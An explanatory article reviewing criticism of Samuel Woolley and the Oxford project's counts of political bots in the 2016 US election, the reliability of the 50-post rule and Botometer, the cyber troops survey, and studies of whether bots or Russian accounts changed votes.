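# Criticism of computational propaganda research on bots, and Samuel Woolley's responses

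## What did the Oxford project claim about political bots, and what was Woolley's part?

Computational propaganda is the use of automation, algorithms and human curation to spread misleading political material on social media. Samuel Woolley, a communication scholar now at the University of Pittsburgh, and Philip Howard, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, coined the term. Their research project on the subject produced widely reported figures on automated accounts in the 2016 US presidential election. Critics have since disputed the figures, the conclusions about the election, and the assumptions of disinformation research more broadly. Some of them dispute claims that the project made outright, while others dispute claims that readers and reporters thought it had made.

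### The terms

A bot is a program that performs simple, repetitive tasks online. A social bot is an automated account that passes as a human user. A newspaper feed that posts headlines automatically is not a social bot, because it deceives nobody. A political bot is an automated social media account used to influence political discussion. A sock puppet is a false identity that a person operates by hand. Woolley told Hendrix (2023), in *Samuel Woolley on Manufacturing Consensus*, that platforms find sock puppets harder to detect and delete than bots. Disinformation is false material spread on purpose, and misinformation is false material spread without that intent.

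The project changed its definition of computational propaganda between 2016 and 2017. *Political Communication, Computational Propaganda, and Autonomous Agents* (Woolley and Howard, 2016) described it as an assemblage of platforms, autonomous agents and big data for manipulating public opinion. *Computational Propaganda Worldwide* (Woolley and Howard, 2017), the summary of a nine-country study, added human curation and required that the material be misleading. The 2016 figures do not show whether tweets met that last requirement, because the team sorted tweets by hashtag and accounts by posting speed, and did not check whether the tweets were true.

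### From Seattle to Oxford

Woolley started a doctorate at the University of Washington in 2013. In FRONTLINE's *Sam Woolley*, a March 2018 interview, he recalled noticing suspect accounts during the Obama campaign, for which he had worked, and during the Arab Spring and Occupy Wall Street. He suggested studying bots to Howard, whose class he was taking. The US National Science Foundation then funded a project at Washington, with Howard as principal investigator, from September 2014 to August 2016. According to CPS-VO's *EAGER*, a listing of the award, the researchers planned to interview people who make bots, build a database of political incidents involving bots, and use the interviews and database to improve detection.

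The European Research Council then awarded a larger grant of €1,980,112 for 2015 to 2020, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Computational Propaganda* (2018). Howard took up his Oxford chair in 2015. In the grant document, *Computational Propaganda* (2015), he called identifying bots and analysing their impact among the hardest research challenges in the social and computer sciences, and critics later focused on those two problems.

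*Academic Curriculum Vitae* (Woolley, 2024) lists Woolley as project manager of the Washington grant from 2014 to 2016, director of research and co-founder of the Oxford project from 2015 to 2017, research assistant on the Oxford project in 2016–17, and co-author of both grant proposals. He was a doctoral student throughout. Howard chaired the committee for his dissertation, *Manufacturing Consensus* (Woolley, 2018), so the two men's publications from these years are one line of work and cannot independently confirm each other. In 2017 Woolley left for the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank. He moved to the University of Texas at Austin in 2019 and to Pittsburgh in 2024.

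Woolley specialised in fieldwork. He told FRONTLINE that he was a qualitative researcher who interviewed the people behind the technology and did not "crunch numbers". His name nonetheless appears on the project's best-known numbers.

### The November 2016 memo

On 17 November 2016, nine days after the election, the project published a five-page data memo, *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election*. Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley (2016) had chosen 47 hashtags and sorted them into pro-Trump, pro-Clinton and neutral groups. From 1 to 9 November they collected tweets with those hashtags through Twitter's free streaming feed, which supplied at most 1 per cent of the platform's public traffic at any moment, a limit they reached on Election Day. They gathered 19.4 million tweets and analysed 18.9 million, from 3.7 million users.

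The sorting was crude. A tweet whose only listed hashtag was #Trump counted as pro-Trump even if it attacked him, and #factcheck counted as pro-Clinton. The authors partly acknowledged the problem when they wrote that sentiment on Twitter is difficult to analyse.

The team classed an account as highly automated if it posted at least 50 times a day on the chosen hashtags, or at least 450 times over the nine days. They found 4,160 such accounts and attributed 17.9 per cent of the tweets to them.

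The 4,160 accounts were about 0.11 per cent of users. Their share of the traffic comes to some 3.4 million tweets, or roughly 90 a day each, while the average account in the sample tweeted once every two days. The 20 busiest accounts averaged more than 1,300 tweets a day, about one every 66 seconds around the clock, which no unaided person could keep up. The 100 busiest produced around 450,000 tweets between them. The remaining 4,060 accounts supplied almost nine-tenths of the "highly automated" traffic, averaging about 80 tweets a day each, or one every twelve minutes of a sixteen-hour day. Accounts tweeting at that pace could well have been run by people who retweeted obsessively.

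Kollanyi and colleagues wrote that extremely active people might reach the threshold, especially by retweeting, and that some bots might lie dormant below it. They thought some of the 4,160 accounts were probably not bots, and they noted that the project's data memos had not been peer reviewed. A human account wrongly classified as a bot is a false positive, and prevalence is the true share of bots among the accounts studied. Calculating prevalence from a count like this one requires knowing how many false positives it includes and how many bots it leaves out. The memo included no error rate, but other researchers later tested the 50-post rule.

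Kollanyi and colleagues were much bolder in the abstract, where they wrote that political bot activity had reached "an all-time high" and that the use of automated accounts was "deliberate and strategic throughout the election". A month earlier, in their memo *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the Second U.S. Presidential Debate*, Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley (2016) had described bots as having a "modest but strategic role" and said that "certainly" not all the accounts over the threshold were bots. Kollanyi and colleagues announced the November memo on an Oxford web page that reproduced the abstract but none of the caveats.

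Fox News' *Debate commentary on social media is largely automated* reported that bots had generated nearly 25 per cent of all tweets about the first two debates. The researchers had attributed that traffic to highly automated accounts, a looser category. TechNewsWorld also called these accounts bots, and quoted Woolley describing bots as "a prosthesis for small groups of people to affect conversation on social media".

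The "all-time high" is hard to find in the memo's own summary of the campaign:

| Sample (2016) | Days | Hashtags | Share of tweets from highly automated accounts | Automated pro-Trump tweets per automated pro-Clinton tweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First debate | 4 | 52 | 23.3% | 4.4 |
| Second debate | 4 | 66 | 26.1% | 4.2 |
| Third debate | 4 | 72 | 27.2% | 6.9 |
| Election | 9 | 47 | 17.9% | 4.9 |

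The automated share at the election was the lowest of the four. Kollanyi and colleagues attributed the fall to the longer sampling period and to operators who disabled their accounts after Election Day. The longer period is a reasonable explanation, since an account had to keep up its pace for nine days instead of four. The disabled accounts explain less, because the vote was on 8 November and collection stopped on the 9th, so they could have affected only one day in nine. Even in the days before the vote, Kollanyi and colleagues estimated, highly automated accounts produced between 20 and 25 per cent of waking-hours traffic, which is below the share at the third debate.

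The gap between the camps grew from 4:1 to nearly 7:1 at the third debate, then narrowed to 5:1, although the abstract could give the impression that it widened steadily. The share of highly automated content that included some pro-Trump messaging peaked at the election, at 81.9 per cent, up from about 67 per cent during the debates.

The phrase "deliberate and strategic" is a claim about intent, which the authors inferred from timing and from the appearance of pro-Trump hashtags alongside pro-Clinton ones. They did not identify who ran the accounts. Both automated campaigns and exhausted volunteers might well go quiet the day after an election.

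### The 2017 case study

The memo lacked evidence from the people who ran the bots, which fieldwork could in principle supply. In *Computational Propaganda in the United States of America* (2017), Woolley and Douglas Guilbeault, who was then at the University of Pennsylvania, combined fieldwork with a new analysis of Twitter data.

The fieldwork ran from February 2016 until shortly after the election. It included canvassing for Bernie Sanders in New York, making calls for Hillary Clinton in Detroit, attending rallies, and two failed attempts to enter Trump's headquarters. The research also drew on interviews with bot makers, digital strategists and party staff. The most useful informant on campaign practice was "Jane", who worked for the Republican National Committee. She said bots were a common tactic in both presidential and lower-level campaigns, but she thought they were a waste of money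 because "likes and retweets don't equal votes".

An example of the kind of activity they had in mind came in April 2016, when the Republican strategist Patrick Ruffini published a list of nearly 500 allegedly automated accounts. Many were urging people who had received automated calls from Ted Cruz's campaign to report him to the Federal Communications Commission. By Ruffini's count, the accounts had sent 400,000 messages about Trump in a month. Most had no followers, and they copied one another's messages. This is better evidence of automation than a high posting rate, but it does not show who controlled the accounts.

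Woolley and Guilbeault drew two ideas from such material. The first is "manufacturing consensus", Woolley's term for creating the illusion that an idea or candidate is popular so that it gains real support. The second is the "democratization" of propaganda, which means that anyone with some coding skill, not only a party or government, can now amplify a message. They thought that bots built by ordinary citizens probably accounted for the largest spread of propaganda during the election, which is hard to reconcile with the memo's picture of strategic campaigners and programmers.

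For the Twitter analysis they collected about 17 million tweets from 1.8 million users between 1 and 11 November. (The abstract of the book version, Woolley and Guilbeault (2018), in *United States*, gives the figure as over 4 million.) This time they identified bots with BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, instead of the 50-posts rule. This machine-learning tool from Indiana University used more than a thousand features of an account's profile, contacts, timing and language to score how bot-like it was. They counted any account scoring above 0.5 as a bot.

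They could classify only 157,504 users, under 9 per cent of the total, and labelled 15,805 of them bots, or 10 per cent. They said the other accounts, more than nine in ten, were private or no longer existed. Whatever the reason, the 10 per cent figure covers only the accounts they scored and may not hold for the rest. It is also about ninety times the share of users that the November memo had flagged in a sample from almost the same days, so the two methods were plainly measuring different things.

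The researchers then examined where the bots sat in the retweet network. They linked users who had retweeted each other and took the largest connected group, which had 38,306 members, including 3,517 classified as bots. They applied k-core decomposition, which repeatedly removes users with fewer than *k* links until everyone left has at least *k* links to others in the group. Nearly a third of the bots remained when *k* was ten. In a separate network of one-way retweets, 204 bots scored above average on betweenness centrality, a measure of how often a user lies on the shortest path between two others.

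These results show that accounts labelled as bots occupied well-connected positions. Whether humans retweeted the bots is a better test of whether anyone listened to them, and Woolley and Guilbeault found 15,904 people retweeting 695 bots. They put the average at about two people per bot, but this must be wrong, because those totals give an average of almost 23. Four of the five most retweeted bots were @TeamTrump, @Miami4Trump, @Bikers4Trump and @RedNationRising. Those names look like the accounts of organisations, and Woolley and Guilbeault had warned that BotOrNot often mistook organisational accounts, such as @BarackObama, for bots. If that happened here, some of the apparent bot influence was supporters retweeting campaign groups they knew well.

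They also compared the largest cluster of bots retweeting one another on each side, and found 944 bots on Trump-related hashtags and 264 on Clinton-related ones. The Trump cluster, unlike the Clinton cluster, was more tightly knit than random networks of the same size. They read this as a sign of coordination.

### Numbers, reach and votes

Woolley and Guilbeault concluded that bots "did affect the flow of information" during the election. Elsewhere in the paper, they wrote more cautiously that bots had the capacity to influence it. This work conflates three claims, and critics attack each one differently.

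The claim that bots were numerous depends on how accounts were classified. It is wrong if too many of the accounts classified as bots belonged to people. The count could also be too low, because Woolley and Howard reported active bot networks that fell below their formal threshold.

The claim that bots spread material is about reach. It can be true even if there are few bots, since a few accounts can post a great deal, but only if the accounts were in fact bots and real people saw or shared their posts. The retweet data are directly relevant here, though they have the weakness about organisational accounts already noted.

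Neither the memo nor the case study measured any effects of bots, including whether they changed votes. A direct effect is a change in a person's belief or vote caused by seeing a message. An indirect effect, which Woolley calls a second-order effect, passes through something else, such as a trending list, a news report or a journalist driven offline. In the 2017 paper, he and Guilbeault called it a "straw-man argument" to dismiss digital tactics because nobody can draw a direct line from social media activity to votes, but they named no critic. Woolley later told FRONTLINE that the project's concern had been public opinion, not necessarily votes. Yet he and Guilbeault had closed their paper by raising the possibility that bots were "a key player" in allowing social media to influence the election in Trump's favour, while leaving the effect on actual political behaviour to future studies.

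## How reliable are the counts of bots and of government campaigns?

The November 2016 memo gave no error rate for its 50-post rule. Michael Kreil (2019), a German data journalist, tested the rule on accounts he was confident were not social bots.

### Kreil's test of the 50-post rule

Kreil gathered 306,954 verified accounts, whose owners' identities Twitter had confirmed, and counted their tweets over nine days in November 2018. He found that 4,475 of them, or 1.46 per cent, met the threshold by posting at least 450 times. Those accounts wrote 4.1 million of the 13.3 million tweets, or 30.7 per cent. The memo's figures were lower, at 0.11 per cent of users and 17.9 per cent of tweets. Kreil saw no reason why bots should be more common among verified users than among people tweeting about an election, and he concluded that the method was flawed.

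Kreil counted everything an account posted, while the Oxford team counted only tweets on its chosen hashtags, so the two results are not directly comparable. An account reaches 50 posts a day much more easily when posts on every subject count. That alone could explain why a larger share of his accounts passed the threshold.

Verification also establishes who owns an account but doesn't show whether its posts are automated. The verified users included companies and news outlets, and a newspaper that uses software to tweet every headline may well exceed 50 tweets a day. The memo's label, "highly automated", would be correct for that newspaper. Kreil named individuals who passed the threshold, including the author Cory Doctorow, with 142 tweets a day, and the German politician Johannes Kahrs, with up to 300. But he did not establish how many of the 4,475 accounts posted by hand.

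His test still shows that a high posting rate cannot by itself identify the disguised accounts that worried the public. Thousands of verified accounts posted often enough to meet the rule, and because their owners are known, they are not bots in disguise. Reporters therefore had no basis for turning "highly automated accounts" into "bots". Nobody knows how many of the memo's 4,160 accounts belonged to people, because finding out would require examining those accounts.

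### Botometer's errors

Woolley and Guilbeault's 2017 case study relied on Botometer instead of the 50-post rule, so criticism of the tool applies to one of Woolley's findings.

Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024), members of the team behind Botometer, explained in their chapter *Social Bots* how the tool's early versions scored accounts. The developers trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees, on accounts already labelled "human" or "bot". Each tree then voted on a new account, and the score was the share of trees that voted "bot". A score of 0.5 meant that half the trees had voted "bot", but Yang and colleagues found that users very commonly misread it as a 50 per cent chance that the account was a bot. Yang and colleagues also acknowledged that accuracy fell for accounts unlike those in the training data.

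Emilio Ferrara, another of Botometer's developers, described an independent evaluation of version 2 in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022). Botometer caught between 92 and 99 per cent of the accounts in three collections of social spambots, but under 3 per cent of a collection of 500,000 "bursty bots". A count made with it could therefore miss most of the bots present.

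Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, focused on the opposite error, mistaking people for bots. In April 2018, at the usual threshold of 0.5, Botometer flagged 47 per cent of the members of the US Congress on Twitter. In May 2019 it flagged 0.4 per cent. Gallwitz and Kreil suspected that the developers had since added the politicians to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the improvement is weak evidence of how the tool would classify anyone else. In other tests in May 2019, it flagged 12 per cent of Nobel laureates and 36 per cent of the staff of the German news agency dpa.

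Gallwitz and Kreil then tried to replicate a study by Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger, who had used Botometer to estimate that bots rose from 7.1 to 9.9 per cent of the Twitter followers of seven German political parties during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil downloaded the parties' followers in May 2019, applied the same strict threshold of 0.76 to 521,991 accounts, and classified 51.8 per cent of them as bots. They saw no reason to think that the followers had changed fundamentally in 20 months, but the tool may have changed. According to Yang and colleagues, Botometer began to return recalibrated scores with version 3, so if the two studies used different versions, a score of 0.76 did not mean the same thing in both. Either way, a measure this unstable is a poor basis for saying that bots increased by 2.8 percentage points during a campaign.

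Gallwitz and Kreil then took every 2,500th account from the 270,572 that Botometer had flagged. They examined the timing of each account's tweets, the software that sent them, and the account's exchanges with other users. None of the 109 accounts was a social bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and others had been inactive for months or years. Gallwitz and Kreil also found that any new account received nearly the maximum Botometer score after a single tweet.

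Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that the best guess for the number of social bots following the German parties was zero. That guess is imprecise, because finding no bots among 109 accounts is compatible with a true share of nearly 3 per cent, or some 7,000 of the flagged accounts. They also did not check the accounts that Botometer had classed as human. Even so, 7,000 is far fewer than the 270,572 accounts flagged.

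Gallwitz and Kreil took a second sample of 132 accounts from a list of 197,971 supposed bots, shared by the researchers behind a study of tweets about vaccines. Eleven of the accounts no longer existed. Of the remaining 121, they judged that people ran 116 and that five were harmless automated accounts. Many belonged to doctors and health researchers. At least two were in the data because they had retweeted an appeal to find a blood donor for a dog, and the appeal mentioned vaccinations. Twitter removes bots when it finds them, so the 11 missing accounts may have been bots. Even if all 11 were, people would still have run 88 per cent of the sample.

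Other teams also found few bots when they checked Botometer's results by hand. One found none among 29 flagged accounts in a debate about masks, and another found only one automated account among 68.

### Why unchecked counts mislead

False positives inflate bot counts most when bots are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 accounts are bots, and that a tool detects 90 per cent of the bots but also flags 10 per cent of the people. It flags 90 bots and 990 people, or 1,080 accounts. Someone who counts the flags would report that 10.8 per cent of the accounts are bots, when the true figure is 1 per cent and only one in twelve flagged accounts is a bot.

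Gallwitz and Kreil argued that such counts are also circular. Deciding whether an account is a bot requires combining evidence about that account with an assumption about how common bots are. If a bot is nine times as likely as a person to be flagged, a flagged account has a 90 per cent chance of being a bot when half of all accounts are bots, a 61 per cent chance when 15 per cent are, and an 8 per cent chance when 1 per cent are. From version 3, Botometer offered a score that assumed 15 per cent of accounts were bots, a figure from a study that had used an earlier version of Botometer. Choosing a threshold has the same effect as choosing the assumption, because a researcher who expects many bots can set the threshold low and find many.

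Known error rates break the circle. The share of flagged accounts is the sum of the correct flags and the mistaken ones, so a little algebra gives:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example this is (10.8 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), which gives the correct 1 per cent. The charge of circularity therefore holds for unvalidated counts. Gallwitz and Kreil went too far when they doubted that such tools could help estimate prevalence at all.

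Small mistakes in the error rates can change the corrected figure a lot, though. If the researcher puts the false-positive rate at 9 per cent when it is really 10, the formula gives a prevalence of 2.2 per cent, more than twice the true figure. The researcher also has to measure the error rates on accounts like the ones under study, which in practice means checking a sample by hand. Woolley and Guilbeault found that 10 per cent of their accounts were bots. With the invented rates above, a flagged share of 10 per cent would mean that there were no bots at all, but if the false-positive rate were 2 per cent, it would mean that about 9 per cent of the accounts were bots.

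### The dispute over definitions

In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023), Cresci, Yang and colleagues answered Gallwitz and Kreil by name. Two of the six authors, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, had worked on Botometer. The group conceded that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem", that no detector can catch every kind of bot, and that researchers should always check some of their results by hand.

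Cresci and colleagues objected mainly that Gallwitz and Kreil had judged Botometer by a definition of a bot it was not built for. They count any wholly or partly automated account as a bot, while Gallwitz and Kreil were looking for automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion. They also accused Gallwitz and Kreil of changing criteria between analyses, for instance over how to treat suspended accounts, and of disclosing no rubric. And they considered public figures, whose accounts often have staff, a poor guide to how Botometer treats ordinary users.

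The last point weakens the test on Congress, but the argument about definitions does less to support the German figures. Gallwitz and Kreil described eight accounts among the 109 that had posted through a game or another platform. A generous definition might treat that as partial automation, but no definition would cover someone who tweeted once and gave up.

Cresci and colleagues had a stronger argument about scope. Gallwitz and Kreil had called the whole field "fundamentally flawed" after testing one tool. Other methods look for groups of accounts that act in unison, and some studies of bots identified accounts that platforms later removed as malicious. But success at finding particular networks does not validate estimates of how many bots there are. The disputed estimates still circulate. For example, Rodič (2025) repeated the German figures without a caveat in the introduction to *Social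 Media Bot Detection Research*.

Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) had already described the confusion over definitions in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*. They wrote that researchers and journalists used "bot" for web crawlers, chatbots, hijacked computers that send spam, automated social media accounts, and even accounts that people ran by hand. Nobody had settled how much automation makes a person's account a "cyborg", the usual term for an account run partly by a person and partly by software. They also described a "ground truth" problem: detectors learn from accounts that people have labelled, and people are not especially good at recognising bots. This also limits Gallwitz and Kreil's inspections, although an abandoned account is not hard to judge.

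Gorwa and Guilbeault singled out as misleading the claim that bots produce more than half of all web traffic. That figure mostly reflects crawlers and similar programs, which never interact with anyone on social media. Woolley gave a version of it in a March 2023 podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Samuel Woolley on Bots, Artificial Intelligence, and Digital Propaganda*, when the host asked how pervasive bots were, specifying that it covered bots "of any stripe". For social media, he said only that bots made up "a very significant portion" of traffic, which does not answer the host's question.

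### Twitter's objection and Woolley's answers

In 2017 Oxford researchers reported that polarising and false news had circulated disproportionately in battleground states around the 2016 election. According to BuzzFeed News, Twitter responded that studies of bots and misinformation based on its public data were "almost always inaccurate and methodologically flawed". It said outsiders could not see its enforcement actions or account for the filters that kept some posts out of users' feeds.

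This criticism has some merit, because a count of a bot's posts overstates what people saw if Twitter hid those posts. Ferrara replied that he and other researchers had already allowed for the filters by measuring engagement, such as retweets. His reply answers the criticism for studies of how people responded to bots, but not for the 2016 memo, which counted only what the accounts posted.

Twitter also had a stake in how bots were counted. Jonathan Albright of Columbia University told BuzzFeed News that platforms want to define the measures of attention on which their advertising income depends. David Carroll of Parsons School of Design said that Twitter had every motivation to discredit even an accurate detection method, though he accepted that it had good reason to hide its own methods from fraudsters. Twitter denied trying to discredit anyone. Its stake does not make its criticism wrong,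 but only Twitter could have tested the outside counts against its private account records.

Woolley had complained about those records a few months earlier. In *The Most Important Lesson From the Dust-Up Over Trump's Fake Twitter Followers*, a Slate article, Hwang and Woolley (2017) discussed a sudden rise in suspicious accounts following Trump. They wrote that the accounts' origins and purpose were "a matter of conjecture" because Twitter did not release IP addresses or registration details. The article came out before Twitter's statement and Kreil's test, so it answers a type of objection rather than a particular critic.

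The lack of data is a good explanation of why outsiders could not tell who ran an account. But Woolley lacked the same data in November 2016, when he and his co-authors called the use of automated accounts "deliberate and strategic". The lack of data is also a weaker excuse for leaving out an error rate, since Gallwitz and Kreil estimated one from public profiles.

Woolley gave a second answer in the Democracy Paradox interview. He said that people, including researchers, tend to describe accounts as either automated or not, whereas "automation exists on a gradient". Bot makers had told him that they could fool the platforms' detection systems by logging on once a month and posting something by hand. Yang and colleagues gave compatible advice, which was to compare the spread of scores in different groups of accounts instead of counting every account above an arbitrary threshold. Woolley's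 point is sound, but it undermines his own counts as much as anyone else's. If automation is a matter of degree, then 50 posts a day and a score of 0.5 are both arbitrary thresholds, and there is no single correct number of bots.

New counts have since become harder to check. Twitter, now X, ended free data access for researchers in 2023, and many projects stopped. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to share data with researchers, but Cresci and colleagues described the application processes as opaque and stringent. Bot operators can also use language models to write a different message for every account, which removes the copied text that helped expose the anti-Cruz accounts in 2016. Cresci and colleagues wrote that such bots evade current detectors.

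### Counting government campaigns

The Oxford project also ran an annual survey that counted countries with "cyber troops", its term for government or party actors whose task is to manipulate public opinion online. The count rose from 28 countries in 2017 to 48 in 2018 and 70 in 2019, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Global Disinformation Order* (2019). The next edition, *Industrialized Disinformation* (Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard, 2021), reported 81 countries and stated that cyber troop activity "continues to increase around the world".

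Emma Briant, a propaganda researcher associated with Bard College, disputed this in February 2021 in WIRED's *The Grim Consequences of a Misleading Study on Disinformation*. She pointed out that the researchers claimed inside the report only that "publicly identified" cases had grown. They had counted public reporting and treated it as evidence that the operations themselves had increased. The press had followed them, with The New York Times writing in 2019 that the number of countries with disinformation campaigns had more than doubled in two years. Briant called the study "misleading, poorly researched and misreported" in *New Op-Ed in Wired on Misleading Research on Disinformation*, which she addressed to fellow academics.

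The survey's method supports her point about the trend. Bradshaw and colleagues searched news coverage for words such as "bot", "troll" and "fake account", discarded the least credible sources, added academic and other reports, and asked experts to review a case study of each country. The team listed a country when somebody had published evidence about it. The total could therefore rise because governments were doing more, journalists were looking harder, or platforms were announcing more removals. In the 2020 survey, the team also began counting state-funded media as government agencies, although it is unclear whether this added any countries.

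Briant's argument is a weaker objection to the finding that there was published evidence of organised manipulation for 81 countries. Bradshaw and colleagues wrote that other activity had almost certainly gone undocumented, so if the underlying reports are right, 81 is closer to a minimum than to an estimate. However, the figure cannot be used as a data point to show that such activity is growing.

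Woolley did not co-write the survey. Bradshaw and Howard wrote the first three editions, and Bailey joined them for the fourth, whose acknowledgements do not mention Woolley. He was the project's director of research until 2017, the year of the first edition. Briant, however, named Howard's work as the target when she publicised her article on her own website. Oxford does not appear to have published a reply.

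## Did bots change election results, and is that the right question?

Woolley and Guilbeault left it to later researchers to find out whether bots had changed political behaviour. Three economists, Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2018), estimated in the working paper *Social Media, Sentiment and Public Opinions* that bots might account for 1.76 points of the vote to leave the European Union and 3.23 points of the vote in the US presidential election. The National's *Twitter bots may have helped Trump and Brexit, study says* credited the 3.23 points to Trump. But in the economists' own model, bots helped Clinton on the day they chose to examine.

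### How the economists reached their estimate

They collected tweets from about a month before each vote to a month after it. They classed an account as a bot if on most days it showed a suspicious habit, such as posting heavily, posting through the night or repeating itself. This method is open to the errors already described. They then counted each side's tweets in ten-minute intervals and estimated how many extra tweets people posted after a burst of bot tweets. Each pro-Leave bot tweet was associated with about two more tweets from pro-Leave people, but the increase faded within two to four hours.

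To estimate what people would have tweeted without bots, the economists set the bursts to zero in their model. In US states where the pro-Trump share of tweets was one percentage point higher, Trump's share of the vote was on average 0.59 points higher, so they multiplied the change in tweets by 0.59 to estimate the change in votes. They did the same with British regions. The table also gives the revised figures from the journal version, *Social media, sentiment and public opinions* (2021).

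| Vote and version | Leave or Trump share of people's tweets, day before the vote | Modelled share without bots | Vote points per point of tweets | Implied effect of bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit, 2018 | 62.76% | 60.69% | 0.85 | 1.76 points for Leave |
| Brexit, 2021 | 62.76% | 60.69% | 0.54 | 1.12 points for Leave |
| US, 2018 | 48.42% | 53.89% | 0.59 | 3.23 points against Trump |
| US, 2021 | 48.09% | 54.13% | 0.60 | 3.62 points against Trump |

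The economists thought these effects might have been large enough to matter in such close votes. But Leave won 51.9 per cent of the vote, and would still have had 50.1 per cent without the 1.76 points. Trump won despite the supposed effect. Even if the estimates are right, bots did not change who won.

There are good reasons to think they are wrong. A state with more Trump supporters will produce more pro-Trump tweets and more Trump votes, even if no tweet changes anyone's mind. The correlation does not show how the vote changes, if at all, when a bot prompts an existing Trump supporter to tweet twice more. Reason's *No, Russian Bots Didn't Cause Trump's Poll Numbers To Increase 1 Percent* (2019) made the same objection to a study that linked retweets of Russian accounts to Trump's polling. As Trump became more popular, tweets in his favour would have attracted more attention.

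Kevin Drum, in Mother Jones' *What Effect Do Twitter Bots Have on Elections?* (2018), objected to basing the estimate on a single day. In the model, bots kept pro-Trump traffic up during the last two weeks of the campaign, but pro-Clinton tweets surged just before the vote and the estimate came out in Clinton's favour. The estimate is not much use because its sign could change with the date chosen.

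The model also assumes that people can react to bots within ten minutes but that bots do not react to people that quickly. The economists' own data do not quite fit this assumption, since bots retweeted popular human tweets within ten minutes, though far less than people did. The Brexit conversion is weaker still, because it rests on 12 regions and its standard error is about as large as the slope. The data are therefore compatible with no relationship between tweets and votes.

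Gorodnichenko and colleagues weakened their claim about the outcomes in the journal version. They dropped it from their concluding remarks, moved the vote calculation to an appendix, and wrote that the correlations "are not causal". In the new abstract, they suggested instead that bots could increase polarization. But in the appendix they still argued that bots could have made a difference in such close votes.

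### What exposure to Russian accounts changed

A better approach is to follow the same people over time and compare those who saw more propaganda with those who saw less. Two teams did this for accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans. People largely operated these accounts by hand, so the results apply more directly to sock puppets than to bots. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* found that trolling fell on Russian holidays, as one would expect if employees rather than software were posting.

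In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) used a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling firm YouGov questioned them in three waves between April and October 2016, and asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers also collected the tweets of every account the respondents followed and looked for posts from the Russian accounts that Twitter had identified. They could tell which posts might have appeared in a respondent's feed, but not which ones the respondent read.

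Eady and colleagues estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one tweet from the Russian campaign, but 1 per cent of their survey respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure. In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, and few of them needed persuading to vote for Trump.

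Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's views, perceptions of polarization or votes. Compared with no exposure, their model put the change in support for Trump at −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. To win, Clinton would have needed Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and the widest of Trump's margins in the three was 0.77 points, in Wisconsin. (Eady and colleagues call this his closest margin, but Michigan's was closer.)

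The estimate covers only Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults. Even the top of the interval, 0.78 points among Twitter users, comes to roughly 0.16 points across the whole electorate, or about a third of a point on the margin if every vote Trump gained came from Clinton. That is well short of what he needed in Wisconsin.

The study was not an experiment, and Eady and colleagues stress that they cannot confidently call their estimates causal. People choose whom to follow, and something else about heavily exposed users could have hidden an effect. Because exposure was so concentrated, hardly any undecided voters saw a great deal of Russian material, and the study provides little evidence about those who did.

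Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, had reached a similar result with 1,239 Republicans and Democrats in late 2017. They found no evidence that interacting with the Russian accounts substantially changed any of six political attitudes and behaviours, perhaps because those who did were already highly polarized. Their data covered only one month, a year after the election, and Twitter had already removed many of the accounts by then. Bail told PsyPost (*Study finds no evidence Russian troll campaign impacted polarization*, 2019) that the results could not show whether the accounts had an effect in 2016, and that the team had not examined effects on public trust or the news cycle.

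More recent work on bots themselves has found an effect, though not on votes. Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024), in *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, studied Twitter discussion of Extinction Rebellion's climate protests in 2019. They matched people who had interacted with bots to similar people who had not, and found that the first group's later posts were more negative. Matching cannot remove every difference between the groups, and more negative posts do not show that anyone changed their vote. Still, the study is better evidence that bots affect people than a count of bots' posts.

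### Harm without changed votes

Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar at George Washington University, argued in a 2019 essay, *On Digital Disinformation and Democratic Myths*, that propaganda could do damage without changing any votes. In his account, politicians restrain themselves partly because they believe that voters are paying attention and will punish them for lying. Karpf considers this belief a myth, but a useful one. If politicians come to think that the public is inattentive and easily fooled, they have less reason to restrain themselves.

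Eady and colleagues raised the related possibility that Russia's campaign had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded. If so, exaggerated reports about bots contributed to the harm, as did the Oxford project's "all-time high" claim. Both arguments are plausible, but neither includes a measurement of the damage.

Woolley moved towards this kind of argument in stages. In his 2020 literature review, *Bots and Computational Propaganda*, he wrote that research demonstrating large offline effects of bots "remains slim" and that few researchers had tied bots directly to electoral outcomes. He also cited studies that had found little effect of online disinformation on people's understanding of politics. He named no critic, but this was a clear concession, since three years earlier he had suggested that bots might have been "a key player" in 2016.

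By January 2023, Woolley was rejecting the question. When Hendrix asked him whether computational propaganda worked, given the mixed messages from researchers, he replied that asking whether it had changed someone's vote or elected a president was asking "the wrong questions", and that such questions were "unanswerable". He explained that researchers cannot easily follow propaganda across the internet when the people spreading it can hide their identities. He did not mention the study that Eady and colleagues had published three weeks earlier. He was answering a general type of objection and named no critic, although he contrasted his approach with that of a political scientist trying to find out whether Russian propaganda had changed the election.

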